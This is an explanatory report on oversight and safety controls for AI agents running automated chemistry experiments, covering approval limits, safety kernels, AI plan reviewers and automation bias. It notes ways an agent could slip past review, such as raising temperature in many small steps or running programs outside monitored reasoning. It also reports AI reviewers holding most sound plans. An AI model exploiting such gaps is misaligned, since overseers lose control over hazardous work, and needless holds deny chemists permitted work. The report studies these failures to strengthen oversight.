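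Before the agent could start the campaign, a researcher had to approve a card listing the permitted wells, the objective, the method, the volume of each sample and the maximum number of measurements. The agent had drafted these limits but could not approve them. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch that let the agent act. The agent then needed no further approval, though software checked each request before it reached the instrument. In the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

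The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. One oxidant clearly did best, and the instrument maker's software gave the same result from the same data. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch. When the software blocked it, the agent posted its request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. The other 11 involved duplicate requests, a busy instrument or a full queue. These refusals show that the checks worked on a real instrument, but none tested chemical safety. Liu and colleagues say the checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous, and they suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a separate chemical-safety agent, to do this before a person approves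 the limits.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The agent had made 11 measurements before the campaign began, and these did not count toward either limit.

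In this case the change only meant measuring some finished mixtures again or for the first time. A staged expansion consists mainly of amendments, because every new reagent, higher temperature or larger volume is one. If the approved route can't handle them, people in a hurry will edit the record instead, and changing 50 microlitres to 5,000 takes no more effort than changing 20 measurements to 30. The team also did not test the emergency stop or a campaign that pauses at a predefined warning sign and waits for a person, both of which staged expansion would rely on.

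Because the researcher wanted every well measured, the live campaign could not test whether the agent made good choices. The team therefore replayed the stored data 23 times, with limits from 1 to 28 measurements, and showed the agent each well's result only after it selected that well. The agent found the best well in every replay that allowed eight or more measurements, usually on about the seventh. Measuring wells in random order would take 14.5 measurements on average. With a limit of four, the agent succeeded in two of three replays, and with a limit of one or two it always failed.

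In the only replay with a limit of 28 measurements, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small first allowance may hinder discovery less than it seems, because an agent with few measurements chooses them more carefully. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with a Bayesian optimiser or a simple fixed schedule, either of which might have done as well.

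### Capability and permission

The Toronto agent could request a measurement but could not start one without permission. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue that safe automated chemistry requires this "separation between capability and permission". A language model may be able to describe any experiment, but another part of the system decides whether to run it. Their list of controls includes restricted inventories, incompatibility screening, lists of allowed actions, hardware limits, staged authorisation and an independent emergency stop. They warn against relying on one generative model to approve the output of another. They consider it an open question how permissions should grow with the evidence.

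*Safe-SDL* builds the separation into three layers. The AI plans in the top layer. A "safety kernel" in the middle layer checks each plan and makes the final decision on whether to run it. The bottom layer controls the equipment and enforces its own limits, so it can still block a dangerous command if the other layers fail.

A plan passes through these layers as a transaction, an idea borrowed from databases. The system logs the request, locks the equipment the plan needs, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation and confirms that the outcome matches the plan. If any step fails, the system cancels the operation and records why. In one illustration, an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts more heat than the reactor can remove, so the kernel rejects the plan. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst over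 30 minutes, and the kernel approves. For new reactions, whose heat release nobody has measured, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until experiments provide better numbers.

The bottom layer can also control how fast a reactor approaches a limit. If the limit is 80 °C and *h* = 80 − *T* is the remaining margin, a typical rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*.

With *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by up to 2 degrees a minute at 60 °C but only 0.1 degrees a minute at 79 °C. The reactor therefore never crosses the 80 °C limit, as long as its cooling is strong enough to keep to these rates. Someone still has to decide whether 80 °C is the right limit for this mixture.

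*Safe-SDL* also proposes six levels of autonomy, from manual operation to a fully autonomous laboratory that it describes as currently out of reach. A system must typically complete hundreds of operations without an incident before it moves from constant human monitoring to working alone within fixed limits. After an incident, it drops back automatically until people have found and corrected the cause.

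A record of 300 operations without an incident would give 95% confidence that the true incident rate is below about 1%. In a laboratory running 12,000 reactions a week, that still allows up to about 120 incidents a week. The estimate also applies only if later operations resemble the earlier ones, and 300 uneventful runs with mild oxidants are little evidence that a strong one is safe. In a staged expansion, a record should therefore count only for the reagent and scale it covers, and an agent should not be able to use its general record to get a new reagent approved.

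The table compares the staged procedure with published systems, including ChemCrow, a chemistry agent. According to *Safe-SDL*, ChemCrow checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and screens for explosive hazards.

| Step | Already in use | Missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent files a request | Liu and colleagues' agent drafted limits for a set of measurements | A request for a new reagent, with hazard evidence |
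| Software screens it | Equipment checks in Toronto; chemical checks in ChemCrow | Both kinds of check before one approval |
| A person approves a scope | The Toronto approval card | An expiry date and a proper way to amend the scope |
| The first run is tiny | Microlitre screens such as the TEMPO project | Heat and gas measurements as a condition for going further |
| Results widen the scope | Chemists deciding between rounds, as with TEMPO | Written rules for promotion and demotion, as in *Safe-SDL* |

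*Safe-SDL* lists the most relevant capability, a laboratory that safely widens its own operating limits, as future research. The paper's first version is mainly theoretical, with results from deployment to follow.

### Could software widen the limits by itself?

In some cases, safe Bayesian optimisation already provides a way to open the space in stages. It requires every trial to be safe with high probability, as *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains, whereas ordinary constrained optimisation requires only the final answer to be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced a well-known version, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the wrong setting can hurt a patient.

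SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people know to be safe. Let *f*(*x*) be a safety score for setting *x*, and let *h* now stand for the lowest acceptable score. From the results so far, the software calculates a lower confidence bound ℓ(*x*), a cautious estimate that the true score very probably exceeds. It admits a new setting *x*′ if some setting *x* that is already in the safe set satisfies

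ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

Here *d* is the distance between the two settings and *L* is the most the score can change per unit of distance. The rule takes the cautious estimate at the known setting, subtracts the largest possible drop between that setting and the new one, and checks whether the result is still acceptable.

Suppose the score is the margin, in degrees, between the highest temperature a mixture reaches and the temperature at which it starts to decompose, and the laboratory wants at least 20. With the heating block at 50 °C, the lower bound on the score is 55. Chemists are confident that each extra degree on the block reduces the margin by at most 3 degrees, so *L* = 3. The software can then raise the block by (55 − 20) ÷ 3, or 11 degrees after rounding down, to 61 °C. The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks. If the lower bound at 61 °C is 40, the software can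 go to 67 °C, and if the bound at 67 °C is 31, it can go to 70 °C.

This method can work for temperature because the distance between 50 °C and 61 °C has a clear meaning, and chemists often know roughly how quickly a reaction speeds up as it warms. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites reactor temperature as a practical example of a safety constraint. But close to a runaway, one more degree can turn mild warming into a steep rise, and an *L* of 3 would be far too low. The method is therefore more reliable in wells small enough for the heat to escape.

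The guarantee also depends on how the software calculates its confidence bounds. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that existing versions of SafeOpt used shortcuts that invalidate the guarantee. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on an artificial problem, using a common shortcut and a value of *L* set slightly too high as a precaution. In 2,862 runs, the algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting. They developed versions with sounder bounds, but those still need a value for *L*. Estimating *L* from experiments does not solve this, because those experiments would have to be safe before *L* was known.

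A change of reagent is harder because there is no natural scale from one oxidant to another. Software can convert the similarity of two structures into a distance from 0 to 1, but a small change in structure can alter the hazard sharply. Suppose two reagents are 0.1 apart, and the mixture containing reagent A starts to decompose at 180 °C while the one containing reagent B starts at 70 °C. If both mixtures reach 60 °C, the margins are 120 and 10 degrees. The score changes by 110 degrees over a distance of 0.1, so *L* has to be at least 1,100.

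With *L* = 1,100 and a lower bound of 115 for A, the rule admits only reagents within (115 − 20) ÷ 1,100, or 0.086, of A. If A's closest neighbour is 0.1 away, the software can never move beyond A. Suppose instead that nobody has tested B, and chemists choose *L* = 500 because it fits the reagents they have tested. B's calculated lower bound is then 115 − (500 × 0.1) = 65, so the software admits it, although its real margin is 10. In this example, any value of *L* low enough to let the search continue is too low to guarantee safety.

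Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm can establish that a setting is safe if the rule cannot reach it from the starting set. People therefore have to supply a separate starting point for each new reagent, using hazard data, calorimetry and a tiny contained run. Software such as SafeOpt could then widen the temperature range for that reagent without approval at every step.

### When is staging worth the trouble?

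Staging takes time and misses some hazards, so it is not always the best choice. Suppose an agent proposes 100 new reagents in a year, and the laboratory can refuse them all, allow them all at normal scale, or start each one at microlitre scale. The numbers in this example are invented.

Each reagent has a 5% chance of being useful, and a useful reagent is worth $100,000. Each also has a 1% chance of a hidden hazard that would cause a $2 million accident at normal scale. The checks and the small first run cost $1,000 per reagent and catch 90% of the hidden hazards. Delays and wrongly rejected reagents cost the laboratory 10% of the benefit. We assume for now that every reagent that passes goes on to normal scale, and we ignore the small cost of a ruined plate.

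| Choice | Expected benefit | Cost of checks | Expected accident cost | Net value per reagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Open fully | $5,000 | $0 | $20,000 | −$15,000 |
| Open at microlitre scale first | $4,500 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Staging wins with these numbers, but a change in one input can reverse the ranking.

| Input | Assumed value | Opening fully is best | Never opening is best |
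|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an accident | $2 million | Below about $167,000 | Above $3.5 million |
| Chance of a hidden hazard | 1% | Below about 0.08% | Above 1.75% |
| Hazards caught at small scale | 90% | At no value | Below 82.5% |
| Chance that a reagent is useful | 5% | At no value | Below about 3.3% |
| Cost of checks per reagent | $1,000 | At no value | Above $2,500 |

The catch rate has the least room for error. If the small run caught 80% of the hazards instead of 90%, the laboratory would do better to keep its list closed. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *Safe-SDL* measured this rate. A measurement would have to include hazards that a short run can miss, such as a stock solution that decomposes over several days.

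The expected value also doesn't show how likely a serious accident is. Under the staged policy, each reagent has a 0.1% chance of causing one, so the chance of at least one accident over 100 reagents is about 10%. Many laboratories would refuse that risk even though the expected value is positive. Opening the space fully would raise the chance to 63%.

The laboratory can reduce the risk by scaling up only the reagents that prove useful. About 5 of the 100 would then reach normal scale, the chance of an accident over the year would fall to about 0.5%, and the net value would rise to $3,400 per reagent. This assumes that useful reagents are no more hazardous than the rest, but the reactivity that makes an oxidant effective can also make it dangerous. If useful reagents were ten times as likely to have a hidden hazard, the chance of an accident would be about 5%.

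## Can reviewers catch what the agent misses?

Staged expansion relies on a person or a second model to recognise dangerous proposals. In the invented example of 100 new reagents, the laboratory was better off keeping its list closed if the checks and the small first run together caught fewer than 82.5% of hidden hazards. Review accounts for part of that catch rate. Neither tests of how well AI reviewers judge synthesis plans nor tests of how well doctors resist bad advice from AI justify assuming that reviewers will catch a high share of hazards.

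### One approval for 384 reactions

Maria planned the 384 reactions of the first Gemini 4 experiment in 30 minutes. A chemist who spent two minutes reviewing each one would need 12.8 hours, more than 25 times as long. At the same pace, reviewing the 12,000 reactions that Molecule.one can run in a week would take 400 hours, a 40-hour week for ten people.

Chemists therefore approve plans, and one approval can cover hundreds or thousands of mixtures. Because the reactions on a plate overlap, this review can be more careful than those numbers suggest. Suppose a plan combines 24 amines with 16 aldehydes, which makes 384 substrate pairs, and adds the same six other ingredients to every well. The plate then contains 639 different pairs of chemicals: 384 join an amine to an aldehyde, 240 join a substrate to a shared ingredient, and 15 join two shared ingredients. Those 15 pairs occur in every well.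 At two minutes per pair, a chemist could review them in half an hour, but the other 624 would take almost 21 hours.

Two incompatible ingredients, both present in almost every well, spoiled the Gemini 4 experiment. Even a reviewer with little time could have checked that pair, so lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why the chemists missed the problem. To catch it, someone also had to know, or at least suspect, that the two would interfere with each other.

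### Testing AI reviewers on synthesis plans

A laboratory could give the first review to another model. In *ChemTriage*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. They built a file for each of 34 published procedures, containing the goal, the criteria for success, the published requirements and a laboratory's records of its own chemicals, equipment and safety controls. They made three versions of each file, 102 in all, which differed only in one of the laboratory's records.

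The reviewer should approve the plan if the record shows that the laboratory meets the requirement, and reject it if the record conflicts with the plan. If the record leaves out a necessary fact, the reviewer should escalate the plan by asking a person for the missing information. In one example, the plan transfers a fixed volume of a reagent solution. If the certificate gives a concentration of 0.48 moles per litre, the transfer delivers the right amount and the reviewer should approve the plan. At 0.20 moles per litre, the transfer delivers only 42% of that amount, so the reviewer should reject the plan. If the certificate gives no concentration, the reviewer should escalate it.

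The simplest reviewer was a single call to Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model. ChemConsensus was a committee of specialist agents for subjects such as toxicity and fire safety. In ChemTriage, a cheaper model first listed every requirement next to the record that supported it, and the review stopped if any explicit success criterion failed or lacked evidence. Otherwise, Sol reviewed the original file without seeing the cheaper model's assessment.

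| Reviewer | Sound plans approved | Plans with a missing fact escalated | Conflicting plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 15.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% |
| ChemConsensus | 51.7% | 14.3% | 75.9% |
| ChemTriage | 38.2% | 84.8% | 90.9% |

ChemTriage was the most accurate overall. It approved 6 of the 66 plans it should have stopped, a miss rate of 9%, and held back 21 of the 34 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 62%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. On the files both completed, Sol alone wrongly approved slightly fewer plans (4 of 64, against ChemTriage's 6), but it did so by holding nearly everything. It escalated 81% of the sound plans and 85% of those with a missing fact, so a chemist could learn almost nothing from its escalations.

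Two thirds of the plans in the benchmark had a problem, which is probably far more than in a working laboratory. If only 50 of 1,000 plans were faulty and ChemTriage performed as it did in the test, it would approve about 5 of the faulty plans and 363 of the sound ones. About 1% of the approved plans would then be faulty, compared with 5% of all plans. Chemists would still have to read the other 632 or so plans that ChemTriage flagged, of which 587 (93%) would be sound.

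The committee had a different weakness. In one case, its software approved a plan even though the agent that weighed up the specialists' reports had recommended rejection. The software discarded any objection that the specialists had not tied to a particular record or published requirement, and it treated an empty list of objections as approval. When Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on the same reports with each of the three possible recommendations, it returned an approval every time. In a small trial of a repaired version, wrong approvals fell from 3 of 6 to 1 of 6, but needless holds rose from 1 of 4 to 3 of 4. A laboratory that uses several reviewers should therefore test what its software does when one of them objects.

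The models had more trouble judging which facts mattered in a full file than reading individual numbers. ChemTriage approved a high-pressure experiment whose records listed a suitable vessel but did not confirm the required settings. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one quantity in isolation, Sol was right in 94% of cases and the cheaper model in 98%, and both noticed all 16 missing values, so most of the errors did not come from an inability to read numbers.

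These results apply only partly to an agent that proposes new reagents. The benchmark compares a laboratory's records with a published procedure, and a new reaction has no such procedure. Some of the errors in the benchmark would waste a day's work without endangering anyone. Zhang and colleagues also did not ask chemists to judge the same files under the same conditions, so the study can't show whether people would do better. Chemists had signed off on every file and its answer, but one of them later re-examined the five sources behind ChemTriage's wrong approvals and found that two needed corrections.

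### Can models recognise hazards?

LabSafety Bench tests models more directly on laboratory hazards, with tasks such as identifying a danger, judging a procedure and choosing an emergency response. *Safe-SDL* reports that models working without supervision frequently failed to identify hazards in the benchmark's complex scenarios, and cites this as evidence that a laboratory needs safety built into its design. The models tested were from an earlier generation.

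Newer tests do not show that the problem has gone away. *LabOPBench* (2026) includes 21 questions on experimental safety and reports two scores for each of eight models. GPT-5.5 did best, with 43% and 51%, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 33% and 41%. The lowest score was 23%. The ranking means little, because with 21 questions a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Still, none of the eight models was close to reliable. The test does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better.

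*LABSHIELD* (2026) evaluated 33 models on laboratory tasks that involve images and robots. The models consistently underestimated severe hazards in high-risk scenarios, and good scores on multiple-choice questions did not predict safe behaviour. Models that reasoned step by step were more consistent and underestimated hazards less often. Reviewing a written plan is a different task, but the gap between scores and behaviour is a reason not to choose a reviewer by its multiple-choice scores.

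### Why a second model can miss the same hazard

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

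A model judging another model's work marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, as Kim and colleagues explain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data as one of several causes.

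The information an agent lacks may be in a company's unpublished test results. A reviewer model from another developer, or a chemist who relies on the published literature, may then lack it too. In that case, a calorimetry test is a more independent check than another opinion.

A different reviewer can still help when somebody has overlooked available information. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4, another company's model, raised this to 56.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

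Zhang and colleagues report that when Sol and ChemTriage were both wrong about a file, they gave the same wrong answer 18 times out of 19. But ChemTriage itself uses Sol, and the two approved so few sound plans that at least 15 of those 19 errors must have been needless holds. The agreement therefore mostly reflects shared caution and is weak evidence about whether they overlook the same dangers.

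### How experts respond to confident advice

Chemists who review an agent's plan see its conclusion along with the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

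Readers at all three levels of experience rated mammograms much less accurately when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of them right when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and the most experienced group did best, with 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the number of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7. It fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

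In both studies, trained people saw a confident suggestion before making a judgement, so the effect probably runs in the same direction for chemists, though its size may differ. An agent's plan may be more persuasive than a category on a scan because it comes with fluent reasons, but *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that researchers have yet to test directly. A chemist who will stand next to the experiment, however, has a personal reason to look for trouble. The greatest difference is that a senior radiologist can draw on experience of thousands of similar scans, while no chemist has experience with a reaction that nobody has run before.

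Reviewers may also develop approval fatigue, reading the next plan less carefully after approving a hundred harmless ones. Neither radiology experiment lasted long enough to measure this, since a reading session with 50 images can't reproduce the effect of months of approvals. But ChemTriage's false alarms show how fatigue could arise. If 93% of warnings concern sound plans, a reviewer who dismissed every warning unread would be right 93% of the time.

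### One catch and one miss

In the two Maria projects, chemists removed DMSO because they suspected it would react with strong oxidants, but they overlooked the incompatible pair in the Gemini 4 plan. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Even if they were a fair sample, one catch out of two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

These cases are not a fair sample either. Calculating a detection rate requires counting all the hazards in the plans, including those nobody noticed because they caused no visible trouble. The Gemini 4 problem was noticed because it ruined nearly all the reactions, and a pair that spoiled only six wells might have looked like ordinary failure. OpenAI describes the DMSO problem only as a concern, and the robots never ran the mixture, so it may have been a false alarm.

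The two cases also differed in difficulty, since the DMSO concern involved familiar chemistry and the one-pot process was new. This fits the idea that reviewers are better at catching familiar hazards, but two cases aren't enough to establish it.

### Strengthening review

Double review is the most obvious remedy. If two reviewers each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% will. If both lack the knowledge needed to recognize a hazard, the second review adds nothing. A laboratory therefore gets more from pairing a process-safety specialist with a synthetic chemist than from two chemists who read the same journals. The second reviewer should also work without seeing the first one's verdict. In ChemTriage, an additional review by Sol reduced wrong approvals from eight to five, a real gain but far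 less than the tenfold reduction that unrelated errors would allow. It also added two needless holds.

Structured questions can improve review with fewer resources. On a set of 30 files, Sol gave 25 correct answers with a short prompt and 29 when it had to match each requirement to a record. It wrongly approved two files with the short prompt and none with the structured one. The test was small, and Zhang and colleagues had used the same files to design the system. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), on AI review of scientific manuscripts, also recommends prompts that tell a model to verify claims, but judges current models unsuitable for screening papers and useful mainly for producing comments under human supervision.

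Reviewers of a plate of reactions could usefully ask which chemicals occur together in more than half of the wells, and what evidence shows that they are compatible. With this question, the Gemini 4 reviewers would have looked at the right pair, though they would still have had to find the answer. Chemists could also write down the hazards they expect before they read the agent's assessment. Doing so would preserve some of the independent judgement that the radiologists showed when they rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly without a wrong suggestion.

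Reviewers can save time by checking only the reactions that depart from approved chemistry. If 340 reactions on a plate repeat approved combinations and 44 contain something new, spending two minutes on each new one takes 88 minutes, compared with 12.8 hours for all 384. Software should find the departures by comparing the plan with the approved record, because an agent that does not recognise a hazard may not mark it as a change. It should also compare the plan with the conditions that people last examined in full. Otherwise an agent could raise the temperature by 50 degrees in ten steps that each look minor. This approach works well when a campaign adds one oxidant to a known reaction, but it saves little time when the whole process is new, because every well is then a departure.

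To measure how good its reviewers are, a laboratory can plant faulty proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers stop. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers this way, planting errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and using a panel of three models to judge whether each reviewer found them. A laboratory would not need such a panel, because it only has to check whether the reviewer approved the plan. Software must stop every planted proposal from reaching the robots, even if a reviewer approves it.

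Testing a reviewer on only a few planted proposals gives an imprecise rate. A reviewer who stops 18 of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could be as low as 68%. If review alone had to exceed the 82.5% threshold from the earlier example, stopping 16 of 16 or 90 of 100 would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it did. The planted faults also have to look natural, or a reviewer might learn to recognise their style. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program could guess the right answer for 92 of their 102 files from the altered record alone. People can plant only hazards they already know about, so the measured rate will probably be too optimistic for new chemistry.

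Physical containment limits the harm from a hazard that every reviewer missed. It includes a dispenser that cannot deliver more than a microlitre per well, a ventilated enclosure and a cap on the volume of stock solution. If 384 wells each held a microlitre of the mixture from the earlier heat calculation and released their heat at once, the total would be about 38 joules, enough to warm two teaspoons of water by one degree.

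Containment also makes review most valuable before scale-up. With these limits and safe handling of waste, a mistaken approval at microlitre scale will usually ruin only a plate, but a mistaken approval to scale up can injure someone. In the example of 100 new reagents, only about five were useful enough to scale up, so a laboratory could spend the 12.8 hours that one plate review takes on a single scale-up decision, using heat measurements from the small runs.

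## Where have laboratory operators drawn the line?

Laboratory operators have published few rules specifically for AI agents. OpenAI has explained what it limited in one chemistry project, and Anthropic has described a way to put limits on machines. Universities and national laboratories have older rules about chemicals, which apply no matter who or what chose the chemical. An agent may face several of these limits at once, and some exist for reasons unrelated to safety.

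### OpenAI's limits on the TEMPO project

OpenAI's stated reasons for its limits mostly concern deliberate misuse, since tools that help chemists make medicines could also help someone make a weapon. The company chose a legitimate problem, improving a known reaction for drug-like molecules, and reports that the experiments involved no toxins, chemical weapons or requests to design harmful compounds. GPT-5.4 had already undergone evaluations with the UK government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI says the system's design makes it refuse requests focused on harmful uses. Chemists selected the proposals, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

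These measures can also prevent accidents, some better than others. Starting with a known reaction is sensible because other chemists have run it and may have reported any serious trouble. But OpenAI limited the reaction class and left the choice of reagents open, so the plan could still include oxidants strong enough to worry the chemists.

Selecting proposals does little to catch this sort of hazard, because a proposal to try mild oxidants does not specify which solvent will go into which well. The chemists corrected the DMSO problem in the detailed plan, so reviewing plans was the more useful check for accidents.

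Control of the equipment matters most when a review has missed something. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether a person must start every run or merely be able to stop one. At 12,000 reactions a week, spread evenly around the clock, a laboratory would run about 570 reactions in an eight-hour night. If nobody is watching, an alarm would have to alert someone to stop the robots.

OpenAI set these limits for a single project. The same laboratory later ran the Gemini 4 project to find a new one-pot reaction, so the restriction to a known reaction was not a fixed rule of the laboratory.

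### Molecule.one's choice of volume

Molecule.one runs most of its reactions in 96-well plates at volumes of 10 to 100 microlitres, according to its *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). The company wanted a lot of data to train models that predict how chemicals react. It says that small volumes and simple robots let it run about ten times as many reactions as comparable efforts on the same budget. It does not mention safety as a reason, but small volumes also make the work safer because they lose heat more easily.

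Cost and data also determined which reagents the laboratory used. For its data-gathering campaign, the company aimed for building blocks 100 times as diverse as those in other screening studies of the time, but it limited the reagents by using only a few sets of conditions that together gave a high success rate. Within months, the laboratory was testing ten oxidants in the TEMPO project, so its robots had not required such a narrow choice of reagents.

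Analysing the results was a bigger obstacle. Existing software could not accurately analyse so many new products at such small volumes, so Molecule.one had to train its own models to identify the products and estimate yields. Until then, testing a wider range of chemistry would have produced results that the software could not interpret reliably. This limited what the company could learn from new chemistry, but was unrelated to whether the chemistry was dangerous.

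Molecule.one's *Autonomous chemistry AI research with Maria™* advertises a "dark" laboratory, meaning one that can run without people inside, and says that analysing a synthesis requires no human analytical chemists. In both Maria projects, however, people handled chemicals outside the wells, where volumes can be much larger. Neither company page lists forbidden chemicals or sets a maximum volume for stock solutions, though the company may have internal rules on both.

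### Google's search for a safer route

Limiting agents to a fixed list of reagents and reactions can keep a hazardous method in use. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how a Google team connected Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents, to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin solid films from hot vapours. The team wanted a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials only a few atoms thick. Earlier methods relied on a harmful etching process, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised a report by The Decoder. Agents limited to those methods could not have proposed a way to avoid the etching.

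After 25 rounds of human feedback, the experiments produced a layered material that resembled the target, although the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. The new method avoids the hazard of etching, but its hot reactor full of reactive vapour is also hazardous. A laboratory would have to compare the two methods before calling the new one safer overall.

TechFeed reports that people led the materials work, shared the biology work with the system, and let it work alone in computer science. The system therefore had the most autonomy where it could not spill or overheat anything. Google may have been cautious, or may have found software easier to run unattended than a partly automated reactor, or both.

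In another experiment, Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes for three semiconductor films to the laboratory's constraints within minutes, and each film grew on the first attempt. The constraints described what the equipment could do, but a recipe can fit the equipment and still be unsafe. The paper's abstract gives no limits on temperature, gases or quantities, though abstracts rarely include such details, so the reactor may still have had limits.

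Google's general policy treats its science tools as advisers. Google (2026) lists suggesting experimental approaches among their intended uses, and Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* describes an agent that reviews hypotheses for safety as well as quality. Co-Scientist played a similar role in an earlier test, in which expert scientists guided its work on leukaemia treatments and decided which laboratory experiments to prioritise (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

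The same survey describes ChemAgents, which carried out six multistep chemistry tasks with real equipment and a seventh in a new laboratory. People had prescribed all seven. An agent can therefore have extensive control of laboratory equipment but little freedom to choose the chemistry.

### Limits on machines

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory devices. Each device gets a driver, software that turns simple commands such as "set temperature" into instructions for the machine. Users describe the device in ordinary language, and the driver produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and what safety limits "will be enforced". The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a heavy robot arm,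 whose speeds and angles a manufacturer could restrict.

An agent can also write a program that sends commands to several devices without the agent reasoning at each step. A person who monitors only the agent's reasoning would miss what happens during such a run, but a limit enforced by the driver would still apply.

Limits on a device do not control the chemistry it is used for. A heater capped at 150 °C can still overheat a mixture that starts to decompose at 70 °C. A robot limited to 50 microlitres per transfer can add 10 millilitres to a flask in 200 transfers. To prevent this, software would have to track what each vessel contains and apply limits to the mixture, as *Safe-SDL* proposes. Anthropic's announcement does not mention limits on chemicals or mixtures, though the full specification may allow for them.

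The quality of the limits also depends on who writes the file. Users can write the descriptions themselves or have an agent interview them about their equipment. Someone should check the file before the first run, because it could contain a misunderstanding from the interview.

Anthropic says that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook the problem for a software bug, and researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners and to publish findings from the preview when it makes the standard open source. It is also preparing a physical safety roadmap to address misuse. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027.

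The early uses of MHS provide little evidence about new reagents. Genentech automated a standard protein test, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran dose-response tests about three times faster than before. Both groups gave the agent new control over machines but used established kinds of experiments.

Numerical limits work better when a few quantities account for most of the danger. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which language models took roles such as principal investigator and experimentalist. People assembled the apparatus, then configured and checked a separate safety agent with preset limits, including maximum voltage and power. Those limits can stay the same from one experiment to the next, whereas in chemistry a temperature that is safe for one mixture may be dangerous for another.

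### A laboratory that customers use remotely

Emerald Cloud Lab runs experiments for scientists who send instructions over the internet. Its software lets users add chemicals it has no record of. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *UploadMolecule*, a user can create a record from a molecule's name, a drawing of its structure or an entry in a public database. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidUploadChemicalModelQ* describes another function, which tests whether the record will be valid.

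These functions deal only with the record, so they don't establish which chemicals Emerald accepts or whether a person has to approve a new one before it arrives.

According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *DefineEHSInformation*, its software also estimates the hazards of mixtures, often by carrying over the safety restrictions of the ingredients. If one ingredient is flammable and another is an acid, the mixture gets both labels. This is cautious when mixing reduces the hazards, as when a little alcohol is diluted in a lot of water. But two ingredients with no warning labels could still react to release heat or gas, and this method would not reveal it.

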